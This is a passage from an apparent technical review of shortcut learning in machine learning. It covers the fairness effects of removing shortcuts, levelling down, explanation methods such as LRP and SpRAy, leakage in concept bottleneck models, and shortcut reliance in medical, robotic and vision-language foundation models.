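Let the true label be *y* = 2*z*₁ + 2*z*₂, where *z*₁ and *z*₂ are core features. The shortcut is *s* = *z*₁ + α*z*₂, for some number α. There is one training example, with *z*₁ = 1, *z*₂ = 0, *s* = 1 and *y* = 2. Many sets of weights fit it, and training picks the one with the smallest sum of squares:

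- Without the shortcut, the model puts a weight of 2 on *z*₁ and 0 on *z*₂. The sum of squares is 4.
- With the shortcut, it puts a weight of 1 on *z*₁ and 1 on *s*. The sum of squares is only 2. Since *s* contains *z*₂, the prediction works out as 2*z*₁ + α*z*₂.

*z*₂ does not vary in the training data, so the data cannot determine its weight. The true weight is 2. The model without the shortcut gives *z*₂ a weight of 0, and the model with the shortcut gives it a weight of α. Removing the shortcut therefore makes predictions worse if α is between 0 and 4, and better if α is below 0 or above 4.

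With more features, the same removal can help one group and hurt another. Suppose *y* = 2*z*₁ + 2*z*₂ + 2*z*₃ and *s* = *z*₁ + 2*z*₂ − 2*z*₃, and the single training example again has only *z*₁ different from zero. The model with the shortcut predicts 2*z*₁ + 2*z*₂ − 2*z*₃, which has the correct coefficient for *z*₂ but the wrong sign for *z*₃. The model without it predicts 2*z*₁ and ignores the other two features. Removing the shortcut therefore makes predictions worse for people who differ mainly in *z*₂ and better for those who differ mainly in *z*₃.

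Balancing the data does not always stop a model from using a shortcut. In another of Khani and Liang's examples, the label is *y* = *z*₁ + *z*₃ and the shortcut is *s* = *z*₁ + *z*₂ − *z*₃ − *z*₄. The training examples are (1, 0, 0, 0), with label 1, and (0, 1, 0, 0), with label 0. The shortcut equals 1 in both, so it cannot help tell the labels apart. Training still gives it a weight of 1/3, because that allows smaller weights on the other features. The first two test examples below are theirs, and the other two are invented to show the opposite result.

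| Test example | *s* | True label | Prediction without *s* | Prediction with *s* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 2, 1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1/3 |
| (0, 2, 0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1/3 |
| (0, −2, 1, −4) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (−1, −1, 1, −4) | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

In both pairs, the shortcut and the labels are the same as in training, yet removing the shortcut helps on the first pair and hurts on the second. Whether removal helps also depends on the other features, so a developer cannot predict it from the relationship between the shortcut and the label alone.

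Khani and Liang then trained small networks on 1,000 photographs of celebrities to predict whether a person was wearing lipstick. One network also received a label for whether the person was wearing earrings, while the other received only the photograph. The earrings were still visible in the photograph, so withholding the label is a mild form of removal.

| Group | Share of people | With earrings label | Without it | Without it, after self-training |
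|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% | 83.4% |
| Only earrings | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% | 58.7% |
| Only lipstick | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% | 84.8% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% | 85.2% |
| Everyone | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% | 83.2% |

Removing the shortcut lowered average accuracy by 1 point but raised accuracy for the worst group by almost 26 points. Judged by worst-group accuracy, the removal succeeded, although the work's title emphasizes the harm. Accuracy fell most for people wearing both lipstick and earrings, for whom the cue had indicated the right answer.

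The results for toxic comment detection are more worrying. Khani and Liang replaced 17 identity terms, such as "gay" and "black", with a neutral token. The largest accuracy gap between comments mentioning different groups fell from 20.5 to 1.8 percentage points for harmless comments and from 70.1 to 28.4 for toxic ones. But among comments containing "gay", accuracy rose by 19 points on harmless ones and fell by 40 points on toxic ones. The classifier flagged far fewer harmless comments about gay people but also missed much more of the abuse against them, so a moderator might reasonably prefer the original.

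Khani and Liang's remedy is self-training, which needs unlabelled examples:

1. Train a model that uses the shortcut.
2. Use it to label a large number of unlabelled examples.
3. Train a second model, without the shortcut, on the original labels and these new ones.

In the linear case, the second model makes the same predictions as the first on natural data but no longer changes them if someone alters the shortcut. The two models therefore have the same gaps between groups on that data, even though only the first uses the shortcut. In the lipstick experiment, the networks did not follow the theory this closely. Self-training recovered most of the lost average accuracy and kept nearly all of the worst group's gain. It helped little with toxic comments, partly because annotators had labeled comments such as "username is gay" as toxic.

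These effects depend on having little data. In a test with pairs of handwritten digits, the difference between models with and without the shortcut shrank as Khani and Liang added training examples. Their results should mainly concern developers with small datasets, including many in medicine.

### Equality by making predictions worse

A fairness gap can close because the worse-off group does better or because the better-off group does worse. Philosophers call the second case levelling down. Mittelstadt and colleagues use the term for losses to the better-off group that benefit no one else.

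Their example is a system that screens for lung cancer and finds a smaller share of cancers in Black patients than in white patients. Suppose it finds 70% of cancers in Black patients and 85% in white patients. Developers can lower the threshold for Black patients until the system finds 80%, though this causes more false alarms. If any further gain would cause too many false alarms, they can still reach equality by raising the threshold for white patients until the system finds only 80% of their cancers too. The system then misses 50 more cases for every 1,000 white patients with cancer, and no Black patient benefits.

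This is the usual result of choosing the most accurate model that satisfies an equality constraint. Changing the predictions the model is least sure about shifts a group's rates with the least loss of accuracy, and both groups have such predictions. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran the introductory examples of two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, and found that both raised the rate in question for one group and lowered it for the other. Standard reports don't show these opposite changes because they give only the difference between the groups.

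Zietlow and colleagues compared fairness methods for image networks on celebrity faces and found that, averaged over 13 labels, the existing methods lowered accuracy even for the group where it was already lowest. These networks make almost no errors on the training data, so a fairness constraint applied during training has nothing to correct. Damaging the network can still appear to improve fairness, because random guessing also satisfies equalized odds.

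More varied data did help. Zietlow and colleagues generated new faces by blending similar ones, which raised accuracy in the worse-off of two gender groups from 85.7% to 85.9%. But the gap in true-positive rates grew from 23.2 to 25.0 points, so a developer who looked only at the gap would have rejected a model that was slightly more accurate for both groups. They also defined four groups by gender and label and generated extra images for whichever was doing worst. This raised worst-group accuracy from 61.7% to 68.1% and shrank the gap from 22.0 to 12.3 points, but lowered average accuracy by 1.6 points.

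Levelling down also happens outside experiments. As part of a legal settlement, Meta adopted a system to deliver advertisements more evenly across groups. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) found that the system reduced the measured differences but also raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw advertisements for opportunities.

Several proposals aim to rule this out. Mittelstadt and colleagues would set a minimum rate that every group must reach. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026) shows that giving more weight to a Rawlsian measure of how the worst-off group fares never lowers any group's acceptance rate before deployment, whereas giving more weight to equality can. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) requires that no group do worse than under the original model.

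Defenders of the 2020 thesis can argue, mostly fairly, that levelling down is a fault of equality constraints and has nothing to do with shortcuts. But the no-harm rule is hard to reconcile with shortcut removal, because a shortcut nearly always benefits someone, and removing it will usually leave them worse off. In the lipstick experiment, the rule would have forbidden a change that raised the worst group's accuracy from 33.3% to 59.1%, because accuracy for people with both lipstick and earrings fell from 95.0% to 84.1%. Such a loss is not levelling down in Mittelstadt and colleagues' sense if the other group's gain depends on it.

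### Who decides what counts as a shortcut?

A hospital's marker on an X-ray is a shortcut by causal, statistical and moral standards alike. For protected attributes, these standards can disagree.

Wong (2026), in *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage*, gave three language models the same symptoms (persistent headache, blurred vision, morning nausea and visual disturbances) and changed only the patient's age and gender. The models sent young women to the emergency room much less often than men of the same age:

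| Model | Young women | Men of the same age |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% | 23.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.7% | 96.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.7% | 66.7% |

The models tended to diagnose women with idiopathic intracranial hypertension, a build-up of pressure in the skull that mostly affects women of childbearing age. For men, they kept a tumour or other mass among the possible diagnoses. The difference disappeared at age 65.

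The association is real, and there is no reason to expect it to fail at another hospital, so by a statistical standard gender is not a shortcut here. But the models used it badly, because a more likely harmless explanation does not rule out a dangerous one, and they rated the symptoms as similarly severe in both sexes. Wong concludes that triage systems should judge urgency separately from the most probable diagnosis. The experiment covers only one set of symptoms, but it shows how a valid cue can lead to a bad decision.

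Causal judgements about a correlation can also differ from judgements about whether it is fair to use. Jones and Glocker describe a dataset in which race is associated with a disease because of unequal access to healthcare. They call this correlation spurious and the path behind it unfair. But if poor access makes people ill, patients in the disadvantaged group are at higher risk, and a model that doesn't account for this will underestimate their need for care. Even with the same data and causal graph, using the association might be right when a hospital decides whom to invite for screening and wrong when an insurer sets a price.

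A longer list of fairness tests cannot settle the question either. Matsui Smola and Smola prove that if two groups' data differ at all, a model can pass any finite list of tests and still fail another one. This is less alarming than it sounds, because their definition counts every statistical difference between groups as a possible violation, including ones that nobody would call unfair. They advise choosing tests to suit the setting, for example equal error rates in criminal justice and equal selection rates in hiring.

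In practice, the developers who choose the labels and the groups make most of these decisions, often without discussing them. The field experts whom Jones and Glocker would consult may not be the right judges either. A radiologist is qualified to judge whether a disease looks different in women, but has no special authority on whether a hospital should give women lower priority because of that difference.

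## Does removing shortcuts make a model's decisions more transparent?

Researchers claim that explanation methods, which estimate what a model's decisions depend on, help people find and remove shortcuts. Geirhos and colleagues expected that removing shortcuts would itself make decisions more transparent and biases easier to detect.

The evidence for the first claim is good when people already suspect a particular shortcut but much weaker when they don't, and hardly anyone has tested the second claim.

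### How heatmaps reveal a shortcut

A relevance heatmap colours each pixel of an image by how much it contributed to the model's output. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, computed such maps with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP starts from the output score and works backwards through the network. At each unit, it divides the unit's share of the score among the units in the layer below, in proportion to what each contributed:

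R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_k z_kj) · R_j

Here R_j is the relevance of unit *j*, and z_ij is what unit *i* in the layer below contributed to unit *j*. The relevances of all the pixels add up to the output score.

In an invented example, a horse detector has two inputs, the horse and a text tag in the corner of the photograph, both with the value 1. Unit A computes horse + 3 · tag = 4, unit B computes 2 · horse = 2, and the output is 2A + B = 10. LRP assigns 8 of the output to A and 2 to B. It then divides A's 8 in the ratio 1 to 3, with 2 going to the horse and 6 to the tag, and assigns all of B's 2 to the horse. The horse's total relevance is 4 and the tag's is 6, so the tag contributed more to the decision.

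Lapuschkin and colleagues compared two classifiers that were both good at recognising horses in PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. For a deep network, the heatmaps highlighted the horse and its rider. For an older type of model, a Fisher vector classifier, they highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a source tag that nobody had noticed before. Editing the images confirmed that the older model used the tag as a shortcut. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the older model's decision but hardly affected the deep network's, and pasting it onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the older model's prediction from car to horse.

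Looking through thousands of heatmaps takes too long, so Lapuschkin and colleagues developed Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) to sort them:

1. Compute a heatmap for every image of interest, such as all the horses.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to the same small size.
3. Group similar heatmaps with spectral clustering, which links similar items and looks for groups with few links between them.
4. Check the eigenvalues that the clustering produces. A large gap between two successive eigenvalues indicates clearly separate groups.
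5. Have a person inspect the few groups that result.

SpRAy found four groups among the older model's horse images. The model relied on the horse and rider in one group, on hurdles and other surroundings of horse riding in another, and on the source tag in the remaining two, one of portrait photographs and the other of landscape photographs.

SpRAy also exposed a shortcut in the deep network. The network accepted only square images, so the researchers had padded the photographs at the edges. The padding on aeroplane photographs was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it. Lapuschkin and colleagues had missed this shortcut when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand, so SpRAy's result is the best evidence that explanations can uncover a shortcut nobody suspects. But a person still has to recognise that a group is suspicious, and Delzer and Bender found that SpRAy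 works poorly when the rare groups are tiny.

### Shortcuts in models trained without labels

Developers often build classifiers on top of a large model that someone else has trained without class labels. A shortcut in the large model can then affect every classifier built on it. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, looked for such shortcuts in models including CLIP, which learns to match images with their captions. (A journal version followed as *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models* (2025).)

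These models have no class score to explain, so Kauffmann and colleagues explained why a model represents two images as similar. They measured similarity as the dot product of the two representations, which multiplies them number by number and adds up the results. For each of these numbers, their method, BiLRP, computes one heatmap per image and multiplies the two heatmaps. The result shows which pairs of image regions account for the similarity.

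CLIP represented two photographs of garbage trucks as similar partly because both had a text logo in the corner. In photographs of fish, all the models relied on the people holding or surrounding the fish, and hardly on the fish themselves. Kauffmann and colleagues then trained simple classifiers on the models' representations and tested them on images where the cue no longer indicated the class.

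| Model | Task | Accuracy, original images | Accuracy, cue uninformative |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Types of truck | 85.0% | 80.5% |
| CLIP without text features | Types of truck | 85.2% | 85.0% |
| Trained with labels | Types of truck | 83.8% | 83.2% |
| SimCLR | Types of fish | 82.2% | 78.6% |
| Barlow Twins | Types of fish | 83.1% | 75.6% |
| Trained with labels | Types of fish | 86.2% | 84.2% |

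In the second row, Kauffmann and colleagues repaired CLIP itself by removing the features in an early layer that responded most strongly to text, which eliminated almost all of the loss. This repair could also help other classifiers built on CLIP, although it would presumably hurt any that need to read text.

They found a less visible shortcut in a simple model that detects manufacturing defects by comparing each product photograph with photographs of intact products. Heatmaps split by spatial frequency showed that the model relied partly on very fine detail in the background. When the researchers switched to a better method of shrinking the photographs, which smooths out this detail, the share of defects the model missed rose from 4% to 26%. Blurring the images before they reached the model prevented most of this increase. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) had already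 reported shortcuts in every model of this kind that it tested, and found that combining several models reduced the problem.

The medical example is less conclusive. Kauffmann and colleagues trained a COVID-19 classifier on the representation from PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP for medical images. It made no errors on the NIH X-rays but gave false alarms for 40% of the images without COVID-19 in a second collection, or about 10 of 25. BiLRP showed that PubMedCLIP represented COVID-19 images as similar because of text printed on them, and the researchers attribute the false alarms to this. But all the COVID-19 cases in the training data came from the second collection, where they made up 272 of 440 images. The classifier could therefore have learned to treat any sign of that collection as evidence of COVID-19, regardless of any flaw in PubMedCLIP.

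### When nobody suspects the shortcut

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations help someone detect a spurious cue they do not already know to look for. They added a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background to one class of training images. The tasks were estimating bone age from hand X-rays, grading arthritis on knee X-rays and recognising dog breeds.

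They counted a model as relying on the cue if adding it to images from other classes changed the prediction to the linked class more than 85% of the time. Normal models had to do so less than 10% of the time. The researchers then compared three kinds of explanation:

- Heatmaps, from four methods based on gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes in each pixel.
- TCAV, which measures how strongly a class score responds to a concept that the user chooses and illustrates with example images.
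- Influence functions, which rank the training images by their effect on a prediction.

When the researchers knew the cue and tested for it, the heatmaps and TCAV usually revealed the tag and the stripes but not the blur. When they tested only medically relevant concepts, TCAV gave similar results for normal models and models with a shortcut. Influence functions could reveal a cue only if the user chose a test image that contained it.

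In one study, 200 people rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers warned only some of the participants about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation shown | Normal model, no warning | Shortcut model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Shortcut model, warning |
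|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heatmap (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both the warning and TCAV rejected the shortcut model. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods is effective when the user does not know the cue. The median ratings are slightly more encouraging. Without a warning, heatmaps and TCAV lowered the median rating of the shortcut model from 4 to 3 and left that of the normal model at 4. The explanations apparently made people more doubtful, but not enough to reject the model.

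Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations contain more information than people can use. For each planted shortcut, they trained 100 image classifiers with it and 100 without. They then trained a separate classifier to identify which kind of model an explanation came from, and tested it on models not used in its training. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. On simple images of shapes, this separate classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time with heatmaps and 80% to 89% with influential training images, depending on the shortcut.

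A detector could often identify the shortcut from influential training images, even when the test image did not contain the cue. However, it had learned from 140 models that the researchers had labelled as having the shortcut or not. A developer with one model and an unknown shortcut has no such training set. The result is a reason to look for better ways of reading explanations, but it does not yet provide a method that this developer could use.

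### Are models with fewer shortcuts easier to understand?

A model that relies on the intended features is not necessarily easy to understand, and can even be harder to follow than one that relies on shortcuts. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) separates the two properties, calling a model interpretable if it gives explanations people can understand, and right for the right reasons if its rules generalise and agree with expert knowledge.

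One model predicted which pneumonia patients would return to hospital. It had learned that asthma lowers the risk, because patients with asthma had received better care. This rule is easy to understand, but it would be dangerous to use. The shortcut of recognising horses by a source tag on their photographs is just as easy to explain.

The intended rule is often harder to describe than the shortcut, and for complex problems people usually cannot write it down. Someone who knows that a network recognises cows by shape still does not know how it combines thousands of edges, or which unusual cow it will miss. Networks also tend to learn the easiest rule available, so removing a shortcut may replace a simple rule with a complicated one. In the earlier exclusive-or example, the shortcut reads one number, while the intended solution has to compare two.

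Removing a shortcut might make a model easier to understand when the shortcut is obscure. For example, networks could identify the source hospital from most regions of an X-ray, a cue too diffuse to spot easily. Developers also benefit from ruling out a shortcut. If they have shown that predictions stay the same when a tag in the image changes, they no longer need to worry about the tag. But they learn this from the test, and the rest of the model may be as opaque as before.

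Adebayo and colleagues provide some indirect evidence by comparing heatmaps for images containing the tag with an ideal heatmap that highlights only the tag. If models without the shortcut were easier to read, their heatmaps should look much less like this ideal than those of models with it. The scores below measure visual similarity, where 1 means identical.

| Heatmap method | Hand X-rays, shortcut model | Hand X-rays, normal model | Dogs, shortcut model | Dogs, normal model |
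|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

On the X-rays, the normal model's heatmaps resembled the ideal somewhat less. On the dog images there was almost no difference, and with plain gradients the model that did not use the tag scored higher. A developer who had successfully removed the shortcut could conclude from these heatmaps that it was still there. The exact values mean little, though, because the similarity measure is crude. In a test by Cardozo and colleagues, heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.965 against the ideal.

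Ross and colleagues come closest to showing that correction makes explanations clearer. They added a grey square to a corner of each handwritten digit. The square's shade indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. A model trained in the ordinary way was 55% accurate on the test images, compared with 96% on digits without squares. Penalising the model for relying on the squares restored its accuracy to the level reached without them.

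In another version, the researchers trained a series of networks without marking the squares, penalizing each network for relying on the pixels that had mattered most to the previous ones. In their judgment, the gradients became more intuitive, for instance highlighting the strokes that distinguish one digit from another, but they did not test whether other people understood the networks better. Some later networks also went back to using the squares. The penalty acts directly on the gradients, so they are cleaner partly by design. Ross and colleagues warn that gradients for individual pixels can still be hard to interpret.

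Some evidence suggests that the same training could make a network's explanations more accurate and increase its reliance on shortcuts. Adebayo and colleagues cite work by Shah and colleagues (2021), who found that gradients often fail to highlight the features an ordinary network relies on, but do highlight them in networks trained to resist adversarial attacks. As described earlier, Moayeri and colleagues found that this kind of training can increase reliance on backgrounds.

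To test the 2020 claim directly, researchers could give people the same kind of explanation for a corrected and an uncorrected model, then ask them to predict both models' answers on new images, including some where the cue is misleading. No such study seems to have been published. The user studies that Adebayo and colleagues review addressed different questions, and their results are not encouraging. In one, people struggled to spot a house-price model's mistakes even when they could see its coefficients. In another, LRP heatmaps improved people's understanding of an image classifier but were of limited use for predicting its output on new images.

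### Models built from human concepts

Another approach is to design the model from the start to use concepts that people understand. A concept bottleneck model first predicts concepts from the image, such as "black wings" or "medium-sized", and then predicts the label, such as the species of bird, from those concepts. A user can read the predicted concepts and correct them. For example, if the model misses bone spurs in an X-ray, a radiologist can mark them as present, and the diagnosis changes accordingly.

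Even when the concepts include only intended features, the background often influences the label through leakage, which means that a concept score contains information beyond the concept itself. Suppose all the birds in a dataset have black wings, but the model gives "black wings" a score of 0.9 when the background is water and 0.7 when it is land. Both scores correctly indicate black wings, so the concept appears to work perfectly, but the second part of the model can separate waterbirds from landbirds by checking whether the score is above 0.8. A user would think the decision was based on the wings when it depended on the background.

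Formally, a concept leaks information about the label if I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y), where C is the true concept, Ĉ is the model's representation of it, Y is the label and I is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) traces leakage to the use of graded scores instead of yes-or-no values. Leakage can arise when developers train the second part of the model on the first part's predictions, or train both parts together. Training the second part on the true concepts avoids teaching it to exploit leaked information. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) classifies leakage as a form of shortcut learning and reports that rounding the scores to yes or no weakens it without eliminating it.

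Leakage is hard to notice because it does not lower accuracy. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that encoded the name of a basketball team in the concept "young", which helped it predict that a person was male.

Low leakage does not guarantee a transparent model either. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured leakage as how much more the predicted concepts reveal about the label than the true ones do, using one training run for each of four designs. Leakage was 0.052 for a standard concept bottleneck model and 0.108 for the worst design. The best design scored 0.002, but only because it predicted the label from the image instead of from its concepts.

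Researchers disagree about how harmful leakage is. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) argues that leakage makes models less interpretable and harder to correct through their concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, replies that some leakage is necessary because lists of concepts are almost never complete. A model that must recognise reptiles but has no concept for scales will fail unless it can get that information some other way.

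Espinosa Zarlenga compared two models that identify bird species from photographs. Both had 22 concepts, and one also had 500 extra units that could carry any information. During training, he filled in the true concepts for the model with extra units and penalised it if it still predicted the wrong species, which encouraged it to use the concepts where they helped.

| | Concepts only | Concepts and 500 extra units |
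|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on species | 47.6% | 73.3% |
| AUROC on concepts | 0.939 | 0.937 |

The leaky model was far more accurate and responded better when users corrected its concepts. He then compared the five inputs with the largest weights in each model for each species. On average, the two models shared 4.3 of the five, about as many as two versions of the concepts-only model trained from different starting points (4.5). Without the penalty, the overlap was only 2.0. He concludes that there is no clear sense in which the leaky model is less interpretable.

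The same penalty can even give an ordinary network usable concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga chose 22 units near the end of a network and replaced their values with the true concept values during part of the training, but never trained the units to predict those concepts. Afterwards, the units predicted the concepts with an average AUROC of 0.81, and users could correct the network's decisions by changing the units' values. This makes it easier to find where a network represents a concept, but it requires concept labels, so it would not locate a shortcut that nobody has labelled.

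These results support the view that people can correct a model despite leakage, but they are weaker evidence that people can understand it. The leaky model's advantage of almost 26 points probably comes mostly from information that none of the 22 concepts describes. Even if the five largest weights belong to concepts, many small weights on the extra units can add up. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that a partial explanation is still useful, and that a model limited to an incomplete list of concepts explains no more and makes many more mistakes.

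That defence is reasonable if the extra information is about legitimate features, such as the shape of the beak, but it could equally be about the background. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage may make shortcuts easier to learn, but sets the problem aside because it affects neural networks in general. To find out what information the extra units carry, a developer would have to change the backgrounds and see whether the predictions change, as with any other network.

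## Do larger models and more data remove shortcuts by themselves?

Most of the evidence so far comes from networks trained for one task on a modest dataset. Many developers now start instead from a foundation model, a large network already trained on broad data, and adapt it to their own task. A model that has seen cows on grass, on beaches and in trucks should be less likely to rely on grass to recognize cows, so perhaps larger models and more data are enough, and developers don't need to remove shortcuts one by one.

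Geirhos and colleagues rejected the idea that larger models and more data remove shortcuts by themselves in 2020, because large datasets still contain systematic biases. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work up to May 2025, still treats bias and distribution shift as open problems for foundation models. Scale does have some effect, though, which a small calculation can show.

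### What more data can and cannot change

In the earlier formula for the log-odds of disease, a cue present in 90% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones adds about 2.2 to the evidence from the signs of disease. The best prediction on data like the training data gives the cue this same weight whether the dataset has a thousand images or a billion.

Scale can still improve the evidence a model extracts from the signs of disease. Suppose a healthy patient has the cue, and a small model extracts evidence worth −1.5 from the signs of disease. Adding the cue's 2.2 gives 0.7, so the model wrongly predicts disease. A larger model might extract −5, for a total of −2.8, and get the answer right. It still uses the cue, which raises its estimate of the risk from 0.7% to 5.7%. Scale can therefore reduce a shortcut's effect without removing it, and it helps least where the signs of disease are hard to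 see.

A larger dataset also contains more examples of the rare combinations. If 5% of cases are misaligned, a thousand examples include 50 of them and a million include 50,000, which is plenty to learn from. But if a combination never occurs, as in the COVID-19 datasets where the source of an image determined its label, more data of the same kind will not add it.

Developers usually fit a classifier to the foundation model's features with their own, much smaller dataset, which can reintroduce correlations specific to that dataset. Kina and Petersen argue that if the features encode a cue that correlates with the label, nothing in training stops the classifier from using it.

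### Foundation models for medical images

In Kina and Petersen's chest-drain experiment, using a pretrained model reduced the shortcut's effect but did not remove it. The network they trained in full on the biased data had an AUROC of only 0.23 on misaligned cases. With MedImageInsight, a pretrained medical image model whose weights they left unchanged, the AUROC was 0.64 before recalibration, still well below the 0.90 on aligned cases. Some of the improvement may come from freezing the weights rather than from pretraining, since a frozen model cannot learn new features for detecting drains.

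Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, tested CheXzero, a model trained on chest X-rays and text without disease labels. In theory, such a model has less opportunity to inherit bias from human labelling. They used five collections of X-rays from the United States, Spain and Vietnam, and compared the model with three board-certified radiologists on 666 images from CheXpert.

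CheXzero was about as accurate as the radiologists or better, with AUROCs of 0.92 to 0.94 on three findings. But its fairness gaps, the differences between groups in how often it missed a finding, were larger than theirs for sex, age, race, and sex and race together. On MIMIC-CXR, it gave ill patients a "no finding" result more often if they were women, younger or Black. The rate differed by about 20 percentage points between women aged 18 to 40 and women over 80. On the Spanish images, the gap between men and women exceeded 5 points for 31 of 48 findings, and the gap between the youngest and oldest adults exceeded 20 points for 45.

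These gaps show that broad pretraining did not make the model fair, but they do not show that a shortcut caused the gaps. Younger patients are less often ill, so at a fixed threshold a calibrated score will tend to miss more of those who are ill. The groups with more missed illness also had fewer false alarms, which is consistent with the model shifting a whole group's scores up or down. Either a demographic shortcut or ordinary calibration could produce this shift. Radiologists read the same images, and the comparison with them makes it less likely that some groups' scans were harder to read.

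Yang, Liu and colleagues suggest that the gaps may arise because CheXzero encodes demographic information. A probe of the model predicted sex with an AUROC of 0.92 and identified Black patients with an AUROC of 0.78, while the radiologists did little better than chance on race. But a similar probe had already reached 0.78 for Black patients on a network trained only on everyday photographs, so the probe result is weak evidence that CheXzero used race in its diagnoses.

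A language model does not have to infer demographics if the prompt states them. *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 286 published radiology cases. The researchers presented each case with eight different combinations of race and sex and collected 123,552 responses. With a basic prompt, they found ten significant differences in diagnostic accuracy between demographic groups. When they asked the models to reason step by step, they found none, and overall accuracy did not change significantly.

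Four of the ten cases of significantly lower accuracy among the four racial groups concerned Black patients. An even split would give two or three, so this is weak evidence that Black patients were worst off. The finding that a stated attribute can change a diagnosis is more robust, and the triage experiment described earlier found much larger effects of gender in newer models. All this evidence comes from medicine.

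### Robots distracted by irrelevant objects

Outside medicine, Sun, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) adapted four robotic foundation models to eight simulated tasks, with 500 demonstrations per task (*Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models*). When they then placed three to five irrelevant objects at random on the tabletop, the robots failed much more often at the same tasks. The accompanying table gives success rates for making coffee.

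| Model | Usual scene | Irrelevant objects added | Usual scene, guided attention | Irrelevant objects added, guided attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 88% | 49% | 89% | 78% |
| OpenVLA | 75% | 41% | 76% | 65% |
| π0.5 | 90% | 58% | 92% | 85% |
| Motus | 93% | 68% | 94% | 88% |

The last two columns show the researchers' remedy. A separate small network marks the robot and the objects that matter for the task. During fine-tuning, a penalty then pushes the robot model's attention towards the marked regions:

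L = L_act + λ · L_AFP

L_act measures errors in the robot's actions, and L_AFP is the squared distance between the model's attention and the marked regions. If the two goals conflict, the training procedure drops the part of the attention correction that would make the actions worse. The marking network is needed only during training.

Extra objects can also get in a robot's way, so a lower success rate alone does not prove that a model used a shortcut. But the guided models were tested with the same clutter and recovered most of the loss, so physical obstruction cannot explain much of it. Without guidance, π0.5's attention overlapped little with the relevant regions even in the usual scene, where it succeeded 90% of the time. As with the frozen medical models, broad pretraining did not determine which cues the model relied on after narrow training.

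### Correct answers without the image

Vision-language models take images and text as input and answer in text. In many tests, they answer a question about a medical image and are meant to use the image to do so. A model that answers from the wording of the question is using a shortcut.

In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested six models, including GPT-5, for shortcuts. On image questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, GPT-5 was right 80.9% of the time with the image and 67.6% without it. Answering correctly without the image is not necessarily a shortcut, because a written case history often contains real evidence. The researchers therefore selected 175 questions that clinicians agreed could not be answered without the image. GPT-5 scored 66.3% on these with the image and 37.7% without it, while guessing would score 20%.

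They then changed details that should not matter:

- Shuffling the answer options lowered GPT-5's score without the image from 37.7% to 32.0%. But shuffling also *raised* its score with the image, from 66.3% to 70.9%. On 175 questions these changes amount to ten and eight questions, so both could be noise.
- Replacing all four wrong options with irrelevant ones lowered its score without the image to 20%, exactly the level of guessing. With the image, the score rose to 90.9%. The model's earlier advantage without the image must have depended on the original set of options, perhaps because it had memorised the questions.
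- In 40 questions, the researchers swapped in an image that made one of the wrong options right. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, although some of the new images may have been harder to read.

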